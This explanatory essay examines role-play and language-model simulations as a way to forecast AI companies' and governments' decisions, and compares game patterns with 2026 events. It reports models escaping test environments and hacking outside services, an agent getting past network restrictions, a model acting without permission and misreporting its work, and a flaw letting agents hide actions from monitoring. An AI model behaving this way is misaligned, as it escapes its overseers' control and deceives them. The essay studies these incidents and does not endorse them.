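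Some models follow a persona less faithfully than others. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes work with the CIA in which a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomacy even when its persona called for something else. A larger model, GPT-3.5, did this less. If Mistral played Alder and agreed to delay a release, the agreement might come from the model's general habits and be weak evidence of Alder's interests.

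### Checking that the model can follow the game

A model can give a sensible-looking answer after losing track of the game, so *Humans Are More Diverse* proposes an audit before anyone interprets the model's moves. The study uses Domingos and Han's race between safe and unsafe development. The researchers first checked that their program applied the rules correctly, then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 41 questions about the game in various wordings and collected 685 answers.

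| What the question asked for | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A rule of the game | 97% |
| The payoff for one round | 100% |
| The final result of a race | 53% |
| The current state of the race | 37% |
| The new state after a move | 22% |
| An expected payoff | 17% |

The model could nearly always state the rules, but it usually got the state of the race wrong. If it fails to identify that it is behind, its risky moves can't be attempts to catch up, even if they look like it. Showing the model a verified calculation raised its overall accuracy from 52 to 76 per cent, so a forecaster should probably have a program do the arithmetic.

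The researchers also told the same game through eight stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant safe, play under six of the stories differed from play in a neutral version, in one case by 34 percentage points, but when Q meant safe, the story made no difference. The model had failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only one time in eight, so these differences probably came from its sensitivity to wording rather than strategy.

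This is a good reason to test a model before using it as a player. But the researchers ran the audit only on Qwen, not on the seven models whose play they compared with people's. Those models may be much better at tracking a race, but the study doesn't show this.

### When the average looks human

The seven models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played both sides of 30 two-company races, producing 60 sequences of moves to compare with those of 340 people. In the table, "began cautiously" is the share of players whose moves most resembled those of the cautious people in the human experiment. The last column shows how much a statistical program's prediction of a player's next move depended on the rival's previous move.

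| Players | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Began cautiously | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 7% |

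GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as people's, but its rival's last move hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's next move. The program predicted people's moves only slightly better than chance, so the weights are rough. The researchers also compared all the sequences with eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them.

This matters to a forecaster who wants to know how Birch would respond if Alder paused. Suppose that people in Birch's position choose unsafe 65 per cent of the time after an unsafe move by their rival and 45 per cent after a safe one. If both moves are equally common, the average is 55 per cent. A model that chooses unsafe 55 per cent of the time whatever its rival does has the same average. But a forecaster who relied on it would predict that a pause by Alder has no effect on Birch, when it would actually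 lower Birch's rate of unsafe choices by 20 percentage points.

Claude Opus 5's average of 33 per cent is misleading in a different way, because no single race looked much like it. The model raced on almost every decision at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Since the three levels were equally common, the average means that it hardly raced at the middle level either. The weight of 43 per cent in the last column is also misleading. Both copies of the model responded to the risk in the same way, so the rival's last move showed which level they were playing at.

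Only the two OpenAI models played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Larger groups didn't consistently lead to more racing. However, adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so the study can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

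GPT-5-nano raced more when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent), as expected if falling behind encourages risk. With a bold persona, it raced more when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). The researchers point out that being in the lead may not have caused the extra racing. Players that race more often also get ahead more often, so the leaders include more players that were already racing.

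The persona had a much larger effect than position did. Switching from the most cautious of six personas to the boldest increased unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, appetite for gambling did not predict how they raced, though nobody had told them to be bold. A forecaster who describes Alder's chief executive as a risk-taker may therefore largely determine the result before the game starts.

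### The dispute over nuclear escalation

Military crises are the best-known subject for games between language models, and the results seem to conflict. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model at a time played eight imaginary nations over 14 simulated days. The nations chose from a fixed list of 27 actions, and a separate model summarised the consequences. All five models escalated in some form, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are long out of date.

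In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. In each turn, a model announced an intended action and then secretly chose its real one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne's paper reports that both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of games. His university's press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure the same way. People often quote it instead as the share of games in which models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) does this, as does War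 on the Rocks.

The paper reports that Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Together, that is 32 of the 42 sides in the 21 games, so at least one side used these weapons in between 16 and 21 games. The popular figure, equivalent to 20 games, could therefore be right. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Payne says that such weapons were deployed in almost all the games.

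Payne's games are good evidence that these models can cross the nuclear threshold, but weaker evidence of why they do. GPT-5.2 crossed it on one of six occasions without a deadline and on all eight with one. However, the deadlines were in different scenarios, whose other features may have contributed. The rules also produced some of the worst outcomes by sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one, as a random accident. These accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks, although it had already chosen very aggressive actions.

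The article in War on the Rocks, partly a reply to Payne, describes a game in which models played two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. The article suggests that escalation depends on the objectives in the game rather than the model's disposition.

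The dove and hawk games fit this suggestion, since they too became more violent when the instructions changed. But the article reports only a few runs of each version and notes that its games differ from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's models had set goals and a fixed menu of moves, while the article's models at first had no set goals and could write any move they liked. Running all four combinations of set or open goals with fixed or free moves would show which difference matters.

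Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, with different countries and wordings, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, although threats were much more common.

Payne's results differ partly because he counts whole games rather than single answers. His games lasted 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of such games. That is still far below the 64 per cent for GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies. The remaining gap may come from the opponent, the deadlines or the pressure that builds over earlier turns, which are all missing from a single question.

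Asking single questions makes it easier to measure the effect of one change. In the same situations, models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The design also showed that the answers were unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, the model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. A forecaster who ran a model once could easily report a chance result as its prediction.

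The models' answers also depended on the options they were given. In a small check on arms control, the researchers added "None of the above" to the original choice between cooperating and refusing. The models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### Models as AI companies' strategy teams

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates something much closer to an AI race. Language models play the strategy teams of six AI companies, along with a regulator and several kinds of investor. Each month, the teams divide their training budgets between research, safety and product development. A program then calculates how capable their AI systems become, how they score on standard tests (benchmarks), and which of 51 customer groups buy them. The published example run covers 40 rounds and uses Claude Opus 4.6.

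The simulation is about whether test designers should keep their questions secret. If companies know exactly what a test rewards, they can improve their scores without making customers any happier. Secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few.

Combining language models with fixed rules makes sense for this purpose, because the program prevents a model from inventing market shares and a researcher can change one rule and see what follows. But Dave and colleagues set many of the important numbers themselves, such as what customers need. They also have few runs with language models, so they use those mainly to study the players' reasoning. The statistical results depend mainly on runs in which simple rules also make the companies' decisions.

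They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions. They stress-tested the simulation and its finding about secret tests, but leave the question of whether the same thing happens in real markets to later empirical work. A company's budget in the simulation is therefore not a forecast of what a real developer will spend on safety. The simulated companies also cannot directly choose whether to release, restrict or delay a model.

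### Copies that make the same mistake

Every copy of a model has the same biases, so extra runs don't correct them. War on the Rocks compares relying on extra runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Suppose that each model's rate of choosing an early release typically differs from the real managers' rate by 20 percentage points, with some models too high and others too low. Running one model a thousand times would leave an error of about 20 points, while averaging single runs of a thousand independent models would nearly eliminate it. But only a few companies make leading models. Averaging five models with unrelated errors would reduce the typical error to about 9 points (20 divided by the square root of 5). The real improvement would probably be smaller, because different companies train their models on much of the same text and may give them the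 same biases.

Using one model for both sides creates another problem. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that a model cooperates more when it infers that the other player's choices will match its own, whether that player is a copy or a stranger. If one model plays both Alder and Birch, they may agree to test their products because each expects the other to make the same choice. Real managers have much less reason to expect that of a competitor.

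### A model that plays its own maker

In a game about real developers, Claude might play Anthropic's managers, or GPT might play OpenAI's. A company trains its model to behave in ways it approves of, and the training data probably include the company's public account of its aims. The model might therefore portray the company as more principled than it is. If the company trained the model not to favour it, the model might overcorrect and portray the company as less principled than it is.

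The forecaster can look for this bias by having each model play each company. Suppose Claude delays a risky release in 70 per cent of games as Anthropic and 40 per cent as OpenAI, while GPT delays it in 60 per cent as Anthropic and 50 per cent as OpenAI. Both models treat Anthropic as the more cautious company, but the gap is 30 points for Claude and 10 for GPT. The 20-point difference between these gaps would suggest that at least one model favours its maker, but it would not show which model is closer to the truth.

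The forecaster could hide the companies' names from the model, but that would remove useful knowledge as well as bias. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues examined, a quarter of those given on behalf of China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Information like this can improve a forecast, but the forecaster can't easily tell whether a model is using a company's real record or repeating its reputation.

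### Outcomes the model may already know

If researchers repeated Green's experiments with language models in place of students, the results would be hard to trust as a test of whether models can forecast by role-play. Green's descriptions and the real outcomes have been in print for about 20 years, so they may well be in the training data. A model could then "predict" that the nurses would settle only because the settlement was in its training data.

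Disguising the names worked for Green's students, but it may not work for a model that can recognise a conflict from its details. Brennan and colleagues mention that Snow Globe's developers have linked it to a database of 496 historical crises, but models have probably learned the outcomes of many of them. The developers have also created personas of past foreign leaders from sources such as Wikipedia, and a model playing one of them may know what that leader went on to do.

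Asking the model to identify a disguised case would catch some of these problems, but training data about the case could influence the model's forecasts even if it can't name the case. A better test would use conflicts that began after the model's training data end. The best test would record every forecast before the outcome is known.

Comparing models with experts is useful but doesn't replace such a test. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated US–China crisis in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. This is a reason to be cautious about using models in place of officials, but the experts were also playing a game, not responding to a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues' own study has no human answers or correct answers to compare with the models' answers, and they recommend collecting expert answers to the same scenarios.

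A proper test should also include a direct prediction from the same model, without role-play. The model might do well in both cases because it was trained on a great deal of text about companies and governments. We would have evidence that the interaction helped, as it appeared to in Green's studies, only if role-play did better than the direct prediction.

The number of conflicts would matter more than the number of runs, because repeated runs of the same conflict don't add new outcomes to check the forecasts against. If the most common forecast across runs were right in 30 of 50 conflicts, the Wilson interval for its accuracy would be 46 to 72 per cent. Language models would reduce the work of running the sessions, but someone would still have to describe each conflict accurately. Green estimates that a good description takes 40 hours, so 50 conflicts would take 2,000 hours, or about a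 year of one person's work.

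## Comparing the exercises with decisions made in 2026

None of the exercises in the last three sections seems to have produced a dated forecast of a release, safety or regulatory decision. *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the AI Futures Project's exercise, comes closest because it gives dates for the actions of an imaginary developer and two governments. But it is one story with two endings, not a count of what players decided. RAND's exercises are meant to improve preparedness, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising reported what tends to happen in their games without saying when it would happen in reality.

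Any comparison with real events is therefore informal. The one below compares patterns from the games with decisions made in 2026, and nobody recorded beforehand which decisions would count for or against each pattern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their patterns from games that ended in July 2024, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit those decisions. That helps a little, but anyone who already knows what happened can still favour the patterns that match.

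### What would count against a pattern

A pattern can be wrong only if some possible event would contradict it. The table lists six patterns from Intelligence Rising and the events that would contradict them.

| Pattern in the games | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern | A developer that delays such a system for that reason |
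| Companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally | Little that outsiders can see |
| Government policy is mostly reactive | A rule that clearly comes before the problem it addresses |
| Players rarely make audits of developers a priority | A government or developer that does |
| Agreements to slow down usually suffer at least one defection | Several agreements that every party keeps |
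| In almost every game, somebody champions safety | A race in which nobody does |

The first pattern is the most useful to a forecaster because it is a count of zero. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered teams the choice to delay. The other patterns are stated with words like "usually" and "rarely", so a single contrary event can't refute them. The records behind them are also incomplete, since facilitators filled in a form about what had happened for only 17 of the 43 games.

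### OpenAI's pauses and releases

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

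OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August.

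OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It went to a limited set of organisations first, and OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Under the definitions in the example about Alder, this was a release with restrictions. But most leading models refuse some requests, so someone who applied those definitions strictly might put nearly every launch in that category. A better option list would separate launches with only ordinary filters from those that reserve some abilities for approved users.

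A second pause followed on 20 September, when an agent in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

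Meanwhile, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

This probably doesn't contradict the games' clearest pattern, but only because that pattern concerns "radically transformative" AI, which the designers compare to farming and the steam engine. In the games, a team usually reaches it near the end, when its rivals are about to do the same. GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to a product that OpenAI had started selling a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI lost much less by holding it back than it would have by giving up the whole race. The pattern doesn't apply to the kind of release decision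 that developers have faced so far, and a forecaster who had read it as "developers don't delay models over safety" would have been wrong.

OpenAI's training pauses better match the games in which players stopped developing AI before it reached the most advanced level, which often led to a good ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought such caution "perhaps less realistic", but the pauses suggest that a developer will sometimes stop without being forced to. However, OpenAI's pauses were partial and lasted days or weeks, while those in the games gave players time to verify that AI was safe.

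The shelving is also hard to code. In September it looked like a decision to withhold the model, although Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* noted that OpenAI would keep refining the underlying system. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this model also reached the Critical level for hacking, and that it was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. The shelving was a delay of a month or two if 6.2 counts as the finished version of 6.1, but a decision to withhold a model if the two are separate products.

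OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company's safety requirements slow its releases. That may well be true, but OpenAI still launched two flagship models in under three months. Forecasters who expected racing and those who expected caution could both cite this record as support.

### Anthropic and the call to slow down

Anthropic also paused some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. So two competitors slowed parts of their training in the same summer, which a simple race model wouldn't predict. But nobody has shown that either company slowed down because the other did, and each could have been dealing with its own security problems.

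On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, he promised outside auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems, equal to that of its own employees, and asked competitors to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. The news agency ANI reported that Altman also pledged to match the commitment on outside evaluators.

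Amodei fits the pattern that somebody nearly always champions safety. That was easy to predict, since an AI race has many parties and only one has to speak up. The facilitators also count even a champion who is only trying to gain influence.

A more specific pattern fits better, in which companies near the end of the games often tried to persuade governments to fund or coordinate safety so they wouldn't bear the burden alone. ANI reported that Amodei proposed outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the steps that would slow development depended on others. The company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause is also consistent with this pattern. The match isn't perfect, because both developers had already accepted some burdens alone. OpenAI, for example, estimated that its new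 monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitored.

The pledges on evaluators are evidence against the pattern in the exercises, where players rarely prioritised audits. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One pilot doesn't show that either company will keep giving evaluators the access that Amodei described.

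### What governments did

No regulator ordered OpenAI's August delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. This fits the designers' view that governments struggle to keep up with companies.

President Trump rejected the calls for tighter control. When a reporter asked on 13 September whether AI needed to slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. But on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. According to the Associated Press (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but is voluntary.

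The accord fits the pattern of reactive policy because it followed a summer of incidents. This is weak evidence for the pattern, since by September almost any government decision on AI would have followed an incident. The accord's external auditor is some evidence against the pattern on audits, but Illinois's audit law is stronger evidence because it creates a legal duty.

Trump's decision is a more interesting problem for role-play. Players told "You oppose guardrails on AI" might never have considered an accord, and they could not have chosen one if their only options were "regulate" and "do not regulate." But if the description had said that he wanted to stay ahead of China and avoid binding rules, players could have seen a voluntary accord as a way to answer public concern while giving up little.

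After Trump's summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Reuters (September 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. Trump's public remarks suggest he would side with the players in Predd and colleagues' Two Moonshots exercise who wanted to counter China's progress, yet his government agreed to talks. The dialogue hardly tests those players' recommendations, because they were responding to an imaginary Chinese crash programme and a government can hold talks while it races.

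It does go mildly against one finding from Intelligence Rising. In those games, replacing a Democratic president with a Republican usually damaged trust and agreements with other countries, and Trump had replaced a Democrat in January 2025. But the facilitators also found that American players weren't good at switching from a president of one party to one of the other, so this pattern may partly reflect how the players imagined a Republican president.

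The European Union moved in the opposite direction from Illinois. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed the EU's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review (July 2026). In some games, governments similarly acted firmly on safety early and then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this happens "sometimes", so their claim would also have held if the EU had kept to its timetable. The duties mostly concern how organisations use AI, so the delay is weak evidence of how Europe would treat a dangerous new model.

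Other patterns remain untested. There was no binding agreement to slow development, so nobody could defect from one. RAND's Breakwater game is about when a state would attack a rival's AI programme, but a real cyberattack might stay secret for years, and forecasters can't score a prediction until they learn the outcome.

### Causes that the games may miss

The incidents seem to have mattered most. OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and the September pause followed another escape. Intelligence Rising includes harmful side effects of AI, but treats them mainly as problems for governments to fix. In the laboratory race, a setback comes only at the end, so no player can learn from it. OpenAI's accidents happened in the middle of the race, when the company could still change course. A game with a few survivable accidents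 might produce more short pauses, and designers could test this by adding them to half their sessions.

Staff may also have put pressure on the companies. A few days before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the labs were gambling with people's lives. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei explained his change of mind differently. The first of his two reasons was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. In Intelligence Rising, two or three people usually play a whole company and nobody can resign in protest, so the game couldn't show whether resignations matter.

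Legal liability is another plausible reason for OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. OpenAI doesn't cite this risk, but companies seldom discuss their legal exposure in public.

Commercial reasons could explain part of the GPT-6.1 decision. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back. A stronger test of the race models would be whether a developer holds back a dangerous model that customers want.

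### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

These comparisons are loose because the games gave no probabilities. When a forecaster does give them, a common way to grade her is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. She takes the probability she gave each option, subtracts 1 for the option that happened and 0 for the others, squares the differences and adds them up:

Brier score = Σ(p − o)²,

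where p is the forecast probability of an option and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2.

In the earlier invented example, the analyst gave Alder a 30 per cent chance of a full release, 60 per cent of a restricted release and 10 per cent of a delay. If Alder restricts the release, the analyst's score is 0.3² + (0.6 − 1)² + 0.1², or 0.26. The table compares her score with that of someone who gives all three options equal odds.

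| What Alder does | Analyst's score | Score for equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Release with restrictions | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Delay | 1.26 | 0.67 |

Lower scores are better, and the analyst gets her best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes. If her percentages are right, her expected score is 0.54. If she instead gives a restricted release 100 per cent, she scores 0 when she is right and 2 when she is wrong, for an expected score of 0.80.

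We can learn very little from one score, because even a perfectly calibrated analyst would get 1.26 one time in ten. Her percentages would have scored 0.26 on OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra and 1.26 on its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, if the latter counts as a delay. The average, 0.76, is worse than equal odds would have scored, but two decisions by one company in the same month aren't enough to show that the method is bad.

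It takes many decisions to find out which of two methods forecasts better. Suppose that role-play's score is better than its rival's by 0.1 on average, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 across decisions. After 25 decisions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.08, so role-play's lead could easily be luck. After 64 decisions, the standard error is 0.05, half the size of the lead. These figures are for independent decisions. Decisions that share a cause, such as the same security incident, would add less information.

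### A fair test on open decisions

The researchers should choose the decisions by a rule, because otherwise they may pick cases that seem to suit role-play. The rule could be to include every flagship model from five named developers over the next two years, and every AI safety bill that reaches a final vote in certain legislatures. For each case they would fix the options, the deadline and the evidence that settles the answer. Here are three possible questions:

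| Open decision | Option list |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce another pause in training its most capable models before 1 July 2027? | No; yes, for less than 14 days; yes, for 14 days or more |
| Which developers will have outside evaluators with the access Amodei described on 30 June 2027? | Both Anthropic and OpenAI; only Anthropic; only OpenAI; neither |
| What will happen to the EU duties due on 2 December 2027? | They apply on time; the EU delays them again; the EU repeals or weakens them first |

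Each list also needs an "anything else" option. The coding rules should be tested on the events of 2026. They should specify whether the August pause would count as a pause, given that some training continued, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra would count as a late release of GPT-6.1. Two coders who haven't seen the forecasts should then decide each outcome.

For each decision, at least three people would write descriptions without seeing one another's work, preferably using different sources. One might interview former employees while another reads company documents and a third follows the regulators. Each description would get ten sessions. At Green's rates, that comes to 150 hours of expert time per decision, or 9,600 hours for 64 decisions, nearly five years of one person's work. Language-model players would save at most 30 of the 150 hours.

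Some decisions are also made too quickly to forecast this way. OpenAI stopped its September training run within hours of the escape, but Green allows a week to write a description. The forecasters would need to prepare conditional questions in advance, such as "If an agent reaches the internet without permission, will its developer pause training?" They could score the answer only if an escape happened and became public.

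Role-play then needs serious competition, with every forecast locked at the same time:

- Experts on AI companies and regulation would read the same descriptions and give probabilities without role-playing. A second group could use anything they knew, which would show whether the descriptions had left out something important.
- Forecasting platforms, websites where many people publish probabilities and update them, would provide a combined forecast. The researchers would record it on the day the sessions ended, because a later figure would include later news.
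- Base rates would show how far a forecaster could get simply by counting similar decisions in the past.

Base rates are hard to use here because there are few past cases. Axios wrote that OpenAI's August slowdown might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks. Of the three Astra models in this section, OpenAI released two with restrictions and delayed the third. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary case to each option, so that none gets a probability of zero. This gives 50 per cent for a restricted release, 33 per cent for a delay and 17 per cent for a full release. Role-play sessions are worth paying for only if they predict better than this crude forecast.

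### When a forecast changes the decision

A public forecast can affect what it predicts. Suppose a newspaper reports that Alder has a 30 per cent chance of releasing its new model without restrictions. A regulator might read this and demand restrictions, making a correct forecast look too high. Or Birch, thinking Alder is about to launch, might rush out its own model and push Alder into the unrestricted release that forecasters had thought unlikely.

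For a test of accuracy, the simplest remedy is to keep the forecasts sealed until the decision. The researchers could leave them with a trusted third party or publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Anyone could later repeat the calculation to check that nobody had altered the forecasts. Developers might still react to platform forecasts, which are already public, but every method would be tested against the same changed outcome.

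Keeping the results secret is hard to defend if most sessions end in a dangerous release. Before the test starts, the researchers should publish a rule for when they would warn the developer or a regulator. If they give a warning, they should report that case separately, because a later cancellation could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that the warning worked.

Researchers could measure the effect of publishing forecasts by releasing a random half of them and sealing the rest. If the published forecasts turned out less accurate, people had probably reacted to them. The test would take far more than 64 decisions, and it would be reckless to withhold a serious warning at random.

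The exercises may also change decisions. Four of the 43 Intelligence Rising games were for groups from AI companies. If those players later persuade their company to delay a risky model, the game will have succeeded as training but made its most specific pattern less accurate as a forecast.
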